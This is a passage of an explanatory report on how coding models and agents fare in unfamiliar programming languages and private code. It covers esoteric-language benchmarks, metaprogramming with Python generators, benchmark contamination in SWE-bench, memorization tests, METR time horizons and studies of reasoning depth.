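To measure how much this strategy mattered, Sharma and colleagues banned it for the two best agents. When limited to writing the code directly, Opus 4.6 solved 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Their Befunge-98 scores also fell by tens of percentage points.

The direct-writing scores are still much higher than the five problems GPT-5.4 solved without tools. If that figure describes the same model, about a third of its improvement in Brainfuck (24 of 74 problems) didn't require a generator. Running programs on its own inputs, keeping its notes between problems and having more turns may all have contributed.

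However, the ban may have removed more than the generator. To enforce it, Sharma and colleagues took away the command line, which the agents normally used to run and submit programs. They write that everything else stayed the same but don't explain how the agents then ran their programs. If testing became harder, the drop overstates the value of metaprogramming.

Python itself wasn't essential. When Sharma and colleagues required a particular language for the generator, the Brainfuck scores were:

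| Language of the generator | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 64 | 79 |
| JavaScript | 63 | 77 |
| Rust | 55 | 79 |
| None (direct writing) | 27 | 29 |

The effect of the ban in Whitespace is unclear. According to the project page for the agent study, the ban barely affected scores in Whitespace and Shakespeare, which the agents already solved without a generator. But in the paper's appendix, Sharma and colleagues write that Whitespace programs have to come from a generator, because ordinary text editing tends to corrupt the invisible characters. They also describe Opus writing an 84-line Whitespace generator before it attempted the first problem.

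If the appendix is right, a generator probably accounts for much of the rise from 0% to 100%. A script writes only the intended characters to a file, without the English text and code-block markers that spoiled many responses in the tests without tools. Without that obstacle, Whitespace is fairly convenient, since it has commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers. This would also explain why Haiku 4.5 solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace but only 5% in Brainfuck.

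### Advice, helper code and more runs

Weaker agents might fail because they don't think of writing a generator, or because they can't write a good one. To find out which, Sharma and colleagues gave three weaker agents help based on the best agents' work.

The help was either written advice or the same advice plus a library of helper code. For Brainfuck, the advice was to treat Python as a compiler, store numbers as decimal digits, test negative and large inputs, and fix the Python code instead of the Brainfuck it generated. The Brainfuck library could assign cells, do arithmetic on decimal digits and print the result. Neither form of help included solutions to the benchmark's problems.

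| Problems solved out of 80 | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference. The agents usually accepted it but carried it out badly. Some left out difficult test cases, edited the generated program by hand, or wrote generators that produced incorrect code. With the library, Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck. It had lacked working code, particularly for decimal numbers, rather than the idea.

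The library provides more than a strategy because it contains finished solutions to the hardest part of most Brainfuck problems. It also came from agents that had worked on the same 80 problems. A fairer test of whether the help transfers would use new problems that need different operations.

The Befunge-98 result needs a different explanation. Sharma and colleagues describe the library as helper code for building generators, but the only code they list for Befunge-98 is a small simulator for Befunge programs. The agents could already run their programs with the benchmark's interpreter, but they can modify a simulator, for example to print the stack and the direction of execution after every step, or run it on hundreds of inputs from a script. They can also read the simulator's code to learn exactly what each command does. GPT-5.4 mini's rise from 15 to 64 may therefore have come largely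 from better ways to check its programs, though nobody tested this separately.

Allowing more runs helped only some agents. Sharma and colleagues capped local runs at 3, 5, 15 or 30 per problem, or left them unlimited. As the cap rose, Opus solved more problems in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet improved in Befunge-98 but not in Brainfuck, where it lacked a working generator. Haiku stayed near four problems in both languages whatever the cap. With a cap of 30 in Brainfuck, the largest group of problems Opus solved took three runs or fewer, and only a handful took more than nine.

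Sharma and colleagues also conclude that extra output tokens help strong agents and not weak ones, but they didn't vary the token budget. They counted the tokens that the three Claude agents used on the first 20 problems in each language. Opus solved all 20 in Befunge-98 with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used, and in Brainfuck it solved more problems than Sonnet with fewer tokens. Finding out whether Haiku would do better with a larger budget, or Opus worse with a smaller one, would require an experiment that varies the budget.

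### What a retry needs in order to work

Kimi K2.5 had almost everything the earlier sections would recommend for checking code. It solved 79 of the 80 problems in Python without tools, so it could write reliable tests, and it could run them an unlimited number of times. It still solved only four problems in Brainfuck. The feedback correctly identified wrong programs, but the model's next attempt was usually wrong too.

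For a retry to work, the agent has to use the failed test to fix the fault without breaking the rest of the program. This is hard in handwritten Brainfuck because inserting a cell changes the distance between many others, so a correct repair in one place can break code elsewhere. With a generator, the agent can correct the function that handles the carry, and every addition in the new program will use the corrected version. Sharma and colleagues saw much less of this kind of repair in weaker agents, which often edited the target program repeatedly, tested one example and submitted it before they had reliable code for numbers.

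Another attempt is also more likely to succeed if something has changed since the last one. In the session behind the transcript, Opus was allowed to skip problems and return to them. On its first pass, it failed several Extra-Hard problems completely, including counting inversions and converting Roman numerals. It solved them later, after building and testing new parts for its library. For the least common multiple of two numbers, it combined its existing code for the greatest common divisor with its code for multiplication. This is only one session, though, and Sharma and colleagues chose the excerpts to illustrate such behaviour.

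### Closed models and public problems

Nobody outside the companies behind the strongest agents knows how much Brainfuck or Befunge-98 was in the models' training data. In one public collection of code, Sharma and colleagues found roughly one Brainfuck file for every 100,000 Python files, and about one Shakespeare file for every 10 million. The training data may still have included examples of metaprogramming, because programmers have published tools that generate Brainfuck.

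The tests were hidden from the agents, but Sharma and Chopra had published them with the benchmark. The rules forbade web searches and reading the test files. In the logs, the best agents built general-purpose generators, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had the answers. Results on a private set of problems would be stronger evidence that they did not.

Differences in agent software probably explain little of the gap between strong and weak agents. When Sharma and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to OpenCode, each model solved only one or two fewer problems in Brainfuck and in Befunge-98. The researchers didn't test Kimi in other software. Differences in reasoning effort are harder to rule out, because GPT-5.4 ran at its highest setting and GPT-5.4 mini at medium.

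The evidence also covers only four languages, all with a complete description and a working interpreter, and the problems are short exercises with exact answers. Metaprogramming helped most in the two languages where code written directly breaks most easily, so it may help much less in a rare language that is easy to write.

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, solved 319 of the 320 published problems, so they can no longer measure how much better newer agents are. Sharma and Chopra planned to update the benchmark on 1 November 2026 with at least 40 new private problems and retest every model. New problems would also help show whether the agents' methods work beyond the original 80.

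## Success rates in less familiar real software

Most programming uses well-known languages rather than ones like Brainfuck, but much of it involves a company's private code, a recently changed library, or a problem with no published solution. It is harder to measure whether success falls in this kind of work, because the usual benchmarks consist of public code that models have probably read. A high score can come from skill, memory of the particular problem, or both.

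### How public solutions inflate a score

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it. Each of the benchmark's 500 tasks comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026), so the issue, the fix and the tests were all public before the benchmark existed.

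A model can benefit from having memorized only part of a fix. In one task involving the Python code checker pylint, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the task description, so a programmer who solved the problem but called the function something else would fail. A model that had seen the original fix might use the right name.

Such tests were common in the tasks that models often failed. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the full benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The audit left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the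 59.4% doesn't apply to them.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which wasn't explicitly requested in the description. In its chain of thought, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2 and predicted that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

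Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. The figure is only a rough guide to the effect of contamination, because GPT-5.2 may have guessed some of the missing details, and memory may have helped it with ordinary tasks too. But an effect of this size could easily change the order of the leading models. The six coding agents in the earlier comparison, for instance, all scored within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified.

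### What three models remembered

To test directly for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the task description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to try different prompts. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each reply contained, and a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given away too much in the strongest cases. All three models reproduced parts of a fix or description for at least some tasks.

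In the clearest published example, Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's identifier. It correctly described the problem, that Django accepted usernames ending in a line break, and reproduced the old and new versions of the code with the right line numbers.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The original fix deleted those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before the fix. The quotation is therefore good evidence that the model had learned the code, but not that it had seen the solution.

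GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix's new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, but put it in the wrong place, so its version is not quite the exact copy OpenAI describes. In the original fix, Django first checks whether the user has supplied the username under another name, such as an email address, and only then applies the condition. In GPT-5.2's version the condition comes first, so those users could no longer log in. A model can therefore remember most of a solution and still need to test it.

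These examples show that the models had seen some of the material, but not how widespread the problem is, because the published analysis doesn't give the number of tasks with strong contamination. Failing to extract a solution from a model also doesn't prove that the model never saw it.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. It argued that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it during training. The audit and the examples are good reasons to give little weight to small differences between high scores, but they don't show how much of the overall improvement came from exposure. A model's knowledge of Django's code also helps people who use it to work on Django, but it makes the score a less reliable forecast for a company whose code the model has never seen.

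### SWE-bench Pro and private code

One way to measure the effect of familiarity is to compare success rates on public and private code. SWE-bench Pro, which researchers at the company Scale AI released in September 2025, includes both. According to the software company Tessl, its 1,865 tasks come from public, held-out and commercial codebases, and its creators described it as contamination-resistant. A lower score on the commercial tasks could reflect unfamiliarity, but it could also arise because commercial projects are larger, have worse documentation, or depend on business rules that only their staff know.

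When OpenAI applied its contamination test to SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. It therefore recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This increase is weak evidence about performance on private code, because it was measured only on public tasks.

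OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Experienced engineers, five for each task, put the number at 249.

Some flaws make a task too hard, such as a test that requires an unstated detail or a prompt that points to the wrong behaviour. Others make it too easy, because the tests cover so little that an incomplete fix can pass. Weak tests were the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and for 4.1% according to the agent review.

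These figures also imply that the best model passed some tasks that looked unfair. Its score of 80.3% means it solved 587 tasks. By the engineers' labels, only about 551 tasks were sound or flawed mainly because their tests were too weak, so at least 36 of the model's successes came from tasks with some other serious flaw. The same calculation with the agents' labels gives at least 26. The model may have remembered what the hidden tests required, worked it out from the conventions of the surrounding code, or guessed well. The reviewers may also have been too strict.

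Broken tasks can't account for the whole rise in scores. Even if all 249 had gone from failed to solved, they would have added only 34.1 of the 57 points. The other 22.9 points would have to come from tasks that the engineers considered sound. Solutions to some of those tasks may have leaked into training data during the eight months, but the models probably also became much better at solving them.

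### Testing for memory by changing the problem

Outside researchers can also look for memorization by making small changes to a problem. Someone who understands how to solve it should still succeed when the wording changes, but someone who has only memorized the answer may not. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues), presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, applied this idea to eight open code models on 19 benchmarks.

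They define a model's *memorization advantage* as the difference between how well it handles material it has seen in training and how well it handles similar material it hasn't seen:

$$ma = \left|\,p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x')\,\right|$$

Here x is the original input, x′ is a similar but unseen one, and p is the probability that the model gives to the right output y. Since the researchers often didn't know what a model had seen, they measured something related. They created five increasingly altered versions of each input and had the model answer each version three times. If Pₖ is the model's average performance on version k, with the original as version 0, its *sensitivity* is the largest drop from one version to the next:

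$$S = \max_k \left(P_k - P_{k+1}\right)$$

Suppose a model's performance on the six versions is 0.90, 0.85, 0.45, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.35. The largest drop from one version to the next is from 0.85 to 0.45, so the model's sensitivity is 0.40. For tasks described in English, Djiré and colleagues used another language model to paraphrase the description. For tasks that start from existing code, they gave random names to more and more of the variables, which doesn't change what the program does.

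| Task | Benchmarks | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | Most of the six | Below 0.4 |
| Writing code from a description | APPS, for the model StarCoder | About 0.8 |
| Writing tests | All three | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs | Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Repairing bugs | The other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding security flaws | CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |
| Finding security flaws | The other five | 0.4–0.8 |
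| Summarizing code | Both | Below 0.3 |

The low scores for Defects4J and CVEFixes are surprising because researchers have long suspected that both were in models' training data. Defects4J is a collection of 854 bugs from real Java projects, and CVEFixes contains repairs of publicly catalogued security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns from these examples rather than memorizing them.

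They also offer a less favourable explanation. If the training data contained many copies of an example, the model may have memorised it so thoroughly that it could still recognise the example after small changes, such as a few renamed variables.

A low sensitivity score could also mean that the model was bad at the task. A model that succeeds 5% of the time on the original problems can't drop by more than 5 percentage points, however the wording changes. Sensitivity therefore has to be read together with the success rate on the unchanged problems, and a low score doesn't show that a benchmark is free of contamination.

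StarCoder offers a rare chance to check the method because Djiré and colleagues list two benchmarks, APPS and CodeContest, among its training data. As expected, its sensitivity was far higher on APPS than on the other code-writing benchmarks. CodeContest, one of those other benchmarks, didn't stand out in the same way, so the method apparently detected one of the two known cases.

High sensitivity is ambiguous too, and the researchers acknowledge that it can come from a gap in the model's knowledge as well as from memorization. Sensitivity was higher for writing tests than for writing code on all three benchmarks, perhaps only because writing tests was harder for these models. The models had 7 to 33 billion parameters and are well behind current ones, and the study didn't include SWE-bench.

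### Newer problems, other languages and new library versions

Comparing results by problem date avoids some of this ambiguity, because a model can't have memorized a problem that appeared after its training data was collected. The newer problems still have to be as hard as the older ones and cover similar subjects, or a fall in success may reflect a change in the problems.

The benchmarks that Djiré and colleagues used allow a rough comparison of this kind. LBPP is a set of 161 Python problems written to avoid contamination and published in July 2024. HumanEval and MBPP contain similar problems from 2021. Sensitivity was generally higher on MBPP than on the other code-writing benchmarks, which fits the idea that models had memorized some of it. But HumanEval is just as old and didn't show the same pattern. The paraphrasing may also have removed details that the MBPP problems needed, so it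 is hard to attribute the difference to age.

Comparisons between everyday programming languages don't isolate the effect of familiarity either. For example, the test agent that Tao and colleagues trained only on Python wrote good tests far more often in Rust than in Java. If the amount of public code were the main factor, the agent should have done better in Java, which has been widely used for much longer. But the issues differed between the two languages, as did the tools for building and testing code, and either difference could outweigh the model's familiarity with the language.

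A model's knowledge of a library can be out of date even when the language is familiar. GPT-5.2 could supply the `edit_only` parameter because it remembered which Django release had introduced it, but it would have no memory of a release that came out after its training. An agent with tools can read the installed code or the current documentation, so a test without tools would make the disadvantage look larger than it is in ordinary use. A fair test would ask for equivalent changes in an old and a new version of the same library and give the agent the documentation for both.

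### New benchmark tasks and work inside laboratories

Models have improved quickly on new tasks as well as on old benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time. METR (2026) found that the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurement in November with tasks that take people far longer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

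The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. As of January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. A later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that different ways of treating the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

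Results are weaker where answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the evaluation designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

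The best evidence about private code comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. Many of these tasks involve internal code, and nobody has published their solutions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed such tasks without human help. The results by task length, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), were:

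| Estimated time for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, and on the longer ones it almost tripled. Leaked benchmark solutions can't explain this. But OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not account for the whole increase. If researchers learned which tasks agents handle well, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

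Benchmark results can still overstate how well models do this work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to check.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that for tasks models complete 80% of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured inside Google. Naam derives the METR horizons indirectly, from the models' scores on a general index of capabilities, so these ratios are less reliable than a comparison in which the same model attempts both kinds of task.

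Unfamiliar code is only one possible reason for the gap. Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test, while a task from a colleague may depend on an earlier conversation or an unstated preference, and the colleague may step in before the agent has finished. People can also misjudge the length of real tasks. Researchers therefore disagree about what the gap means, as Newsroom America notes.

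Success also varies widely between kinds of work at the same company. From August to mid-October 2026, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Both kinds of work use private systems, so the difference between public and private code can't explain the gap. Monitoring mostly requires an agent to notice and report problems. Code that serves models has to work with many other components and run fast enough under heavy use, which makes it harder to write and check.

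## Why success falls with distance from existing solutions

A model may solve a problem in Python and fail it in Brainfuck for several reasons, and each suggests a different remedy. There are five main explanations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too little training data | Success rises with the amount of code or the number of examples in the language, even if nothing else changes |
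| Languages that are hard for anyone | A rare but convenient language causes little trouble, and a common but awkward one causes a lot |
| Long programs whose state is hard to track | Success falls as a task gets longer, even in familiar notation, and recovers when a program does the bookkeeping |
| A verifier that shares the solver's ignorance | Checks by the same or a similar model miss the errors, and outside checks expose them |
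| No tools to turn the task into a familiar one | The same model succeeds once it can do the work in a language it knows |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Brainfuck is rare, awkward and long-winded, so a low score on Brainfuck tasks is consistent with most of them. Experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed are the most useful for telling them apart.

### What repository counts explain

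If scarcity alone decided success, models would do best in the languages with the most public code. The table compares repository counts with results from both studies of esoteric languages. The third column adds up the problems five models solved across all five prompting methods in Sharma and Chopra's tests. The last column averages the results of the six coding agents Sharma and colleagues tested.

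| Language | Tagged repositories | Solved without tools, out of 2,000 | Average agent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 53 | 35% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 84% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 90 | 48% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 3 | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 19 | 48% |

Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace, yet models without tools solved 90 problems in Befunge-98 and none in Whitespace. For these models, the rank correlation between repositories and problems solved is only 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For the agents, it is −0.4, which means they tended to do worse in languages with more repositories. For example, Brainfuck has 184 times as many repositories as Shakespeare, but the agents did worse in Brainfuck.

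With so few languages, neither correlation is strong evidence by itself. Repository counts are a rough measure of exposure, because a model can also learn a language from tutorials and forum posts. Languages with less than a certain amount of code might also all be about equally unfamiliar. Python and JavaScript each have more than 300 times as many repositories as any of the five esoteric languages, but the counts don't explain the differences among those five.

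How easy each language is to program in fits the agents' scores better. The agents did best in Whitespace, which has commands for arithmetic and for reading whole numbers, and worst in Brainfuck, whose only arithmetic is adding or subtracting 1 and which reads one character at a time. Sharma and colleagues note that solutions in Whitespace and Shakespeare are often short or structured enough to write directly.

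### Whether the languages are simply too hard

Sharma and Chopra respond to this objection in an appendix, arguing that difficulty alone can't explain such low scores. They point out that AI systems solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Another system found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years, and another addressed 13 of 700 mathematical problems listed as open in a public database. Models also do well in Rust, which has less public code than Python. Sharma and Chopra conclude that success collapses only when a hard task is written in a notation that is almost absent from the training data.

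Most of this evidence concerns hard problems, but the 80 problems in EsoLang-Bench aren't hard, as the perfect scores in Python show. The more serious objection is that the languages are hard to write in. Adding two numbers is a simple idea that Brainfuck's notation makes difficult to express, whereas an olympiad problem requires a difficult idea in a comfortable notation. In their main text, Sharma and Chopra describe the deliberately exotic syntax as the more important of the two causes of low scores.

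The examples are also weaker than they look. Thirteen of 700 problems is under 2%, which contradicts the claim that hard problems don't produce single-digit success rates. Eight of those 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Several of the mathematical systems also tried many candidates and checked them with a program, so it is fairer to compare them with coding agents than with a single response. Rust is both far more common and far more convenient than Brainfuck, so high scores in Rust can't show which difference matters.

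The later agent scores undermine the claim that scarce training data puts an upper limit on success. With the same training data, GPT-5.4 solved 50 more Brainfuck problems when it could write a generator than when it had to write the code directly. Scarcity may still explain why writing the code directly was so unreliable, but a model can make up for it if it can do most of the work in another language.

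Sharma and Chopra's explanation of the 0% success rate in Whitespace also combines scarcity with other causes. They say that models have seen very few Whitespace programs, that any visible character makes a program fail, and that the commands are long invisible sequences with no visible reference points. They proposed Whitespace as an early indicator of whether models were getting better at learning unfamiliar syntax, but in the agent study it was the easiest of the four languages, and three agents solved all 80 problems.

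The models could evidently learn Whitespace's commands from documentation when they had a script to write the invisible characters. Without tools, they probably failed because they couldn't reliably output a program made only of those characters. More exposure to Whitespace might have taught them to do so, but trouble outputting the characters is a much narrower problem than not understanding the language.

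### Adding examples and changing one rule

Examples in the prompt give a model some exposure to a language without changing its training. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested this in four languages. Models wrote programs, and the researchers checked them by hand and put the correct ones into later prompts. Solutions from a DeepSeek model raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%. In Minipy, another language derived from Python, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 51% to 65%.

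These gains fit the data explanation, since the model had more examples of the language, which was no easier than before. But the examples were solutions to similar problems, so they may have shown the model how to solve the problems as well as how to write the language. People also checked the programs; otherwise, wrong ones would have entered the prompts and could have taught the model false rules. A few examples don't replace extensive exposure to a language, since about 70% of the Pyth problems remained unsolved even with them.

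Another approach is to start from a familiar task and change one rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, did this for 11 tasks. For programming, they described an imaginary language, ThonPy, which is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. If `xs` is [4, 7, 9], then `xs[1]` is 7 in Python and 4 in ThonPy. Models had to write ThonPy programs for HumanEval problems and predict the output of ThonPy programs.

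Wu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with altered rules, such as addition in base 8, 9, 11 and 16 instead of base 10. A model might fail because it ignored the new rule, so they also asked much simpler questions, such as looking up one item in a list or, for the arithmetic task, saying which number comes next. The 2023 models they tested, including GPT-4, did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals.

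That supports the data explanation because the reasoning procedure stayed the same and only the familiar convention changed. It doesn't show how well current models would do. Changing a convention can also add work. A programmer used to Python has to adjust every index in ThonPy, and one missed adjustment can break the program.

*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that models may fail letter-sequence puzzles in a scrambled alphabet because of their well-known difficulties with counting, even if they can handle the analogy. To find the letter after a given one, a model has to locate its position in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting. A lower score can't be attributed to unfamiliarity alone unless the altered task requires the same amount of counting and bookkeeping as the original.

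### Does chain of thought work only near its training data?

In 2025, researchers debated a stronger version of the data explanation, that chain-of-thought reasoning mostly reproduces patterns from training. For *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what each model had seen. The task was to transform short strings of letters. One operation, *rotate*, moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other, *shift*, moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each question combined two operations, and the chain of thought contained the result of the first.

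The models got the whole chain right 100% of the time on combinations of operations from training, but only 0.01% of the time on new combinations of operations they had already learned. In one test, a model had practised every pair of operations except two shifts in a row. It wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly every time but almost never gave the right final answer. In another, the model had practised rotate and shift in only one order and was tested on the other. It always wrote the wrong reasoning but gave the right answer, because the order doesn't change the result. APPLE becomes CCYRN either way.

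The models also failed when the strings were one letter longer or shorter than in training, and they often added or removed letters to restore the familiar length. But when Zhao and colleagues trained them further on data of which about 0.015% was of the unseen kind, the models quickly learned the new combinations. This is good causal evidence for the data explanation, at least in small models, because the operations didn't get any easier. It also suggests that the models had already learned most of what they needed and lacked only a little practice in combining it.

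Zhao and colleagues support their argument with a theorem. Let Δ be the distance between the training and test distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap at all. Let B be the largest possible loss on a question and n the number of training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on the test satisfies

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

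The theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it can guarantee success close to the training data but can't predict failure far from it. If none of the test questions could occur in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is then consistent with both a perfect score and complete failure, so the case for fragility depends on the experiments.

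In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the task involves only computation. A model following a fixed procedure never has to choose between approaches, so it has no reason to write "wait" and try something else. Goedecke also argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to represent reasoning models, and that people reason badly outside their own fields too.

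The objection about size is weaker now that Zhao and colleagues have reported similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters that they fine-tuned on the task. The comparison with people matters for deciding what counts as "real" reasoning, but it doesn't affect whether success falls on unfamiliar tasks. The point about computation limits how far the results apply to open-ended problems, but it matters less for tracing a Brainfuck program, which also requires following fixed rules exactly.

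Other experiments give mixed results on whether models can combine skills in new ways. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) trained a model on two operations separately and then tested them together. The model got every combined question wrong, and reinforcement learning didn't help. GRPO, described earlier, compares each response's reward with the average for its group, so if every response is wrong, there is no better one to reinforce. Reinforcement learning did improve performance when the initial training included a modest share of combined questions.

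Larger models with broad training do better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems so that a model needed the answer to one before it could solve the next. Training on chains of two raised accuracy on chains of three, compared with reinforcement learning on the separate problems:

| Model size | Trained on separate problems | Trained on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8B | 46.4% | 73.7% |
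| 14B | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30B | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and use arrangements they hadn't practised. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on forms such as a − (b × (c + d)), where the nesting is on the right. This may be because a model writing from left to right has to choose a before it has worked out the rest.

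Models can sometimes go beyond their training data, but their success depends on how new the combination of operations is. A large model has probably already learned many ways of combining operations, so the toy experiments are a poor match for its training data. In several of these studies, a small amount of relevant practice made a large difference, so having some experience may matter more than having as much as a model has with Python.

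### Depth without unfamiliar notation

Long tasks can be difficult even when a model knows every symbol and rule. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ConvexBench* by asking models to classify functions as convex, concave or neither. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The researchers built long expressions by nesting functions up to 100 levels deep. The answer can be worked out one level at a time using standard rules, such as the rule that an increasing convex function of a convex function is convex.

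Liu and colleagues tested the models on 100 convex, 100 concave and 100 other functions at each depth. They scored the models by *F1*, which combines how often a label is right when the model uses it with the share of true cases it finds. At depth 2, the average F1 over the three labels was 1.0. At depth 100, it was about 0.2 for GPT-5 and Qwen3-30B. The deepest expressions averaged only 1,912 tokens, far below the models' input limits.

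Sharma and Chopra cite this result as evidence that depth causes a gradual decline, in contrast to the sudden fall to 0% in unfamiliar languages. But complete failure would not score 0 here, because a model that always answered "neither" would get an F1 of 0.17. The models came close to doing this at great depth, where they recognised almost no convex or concave functions. Depth alone can therefore cause nearly complete failure, even in familiar notation.

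Liu and colleagues found two common problems in the reasoning. The models lost track of parentheses, for instance treating g(h(x) + k(x)) as g(h(x)) + k(x). They also stopped working through the expression and guessed from a small part of it. They used more reasoning tokens as the expressions got deeper, up to a certain depth, after which the number levelled off or fell.

To remove the parsing problem, Liu and colleagues used a program to split each expression into a list of small steps. This helped a lot, especially for the stronger models. They then had the model handle each step in a separate call, but it still made mistakes late in the list when each call included all the earlier results. When each call included only the results its step depended on, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-30B all reached an F1 of 1.0 at depth 100. For strong models, this method could cost up to ten times as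 much as reasoning over the whole list at once, with little extra benefit.

The finest division produced 146 steps at that depth. As in long Brainfuck programs, small error rates compound. A model that got each step right 99% of the time would complete all 146 correctly only 23% of the time, but at 99.99% it would do so 98.5% of the time. A slight improvement in the reliability of each step can therefore raise the score greatly, even if the model learns no new mathematics.

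This strongly supports the state-tracking explanation. The parser keeps track of parentheses much as an agent's Python generator keeps track of memory cells when it writes Brainfuck. ConvexBench can't show how much of the fall in success on Brainfuck comes from state tracking, though, because Brainfuck's commands are also unfamiliar. Expressions nested 100 levels deep are presumably rare in training data too, so the test doesn't completely separate depth from unfamiliarity.

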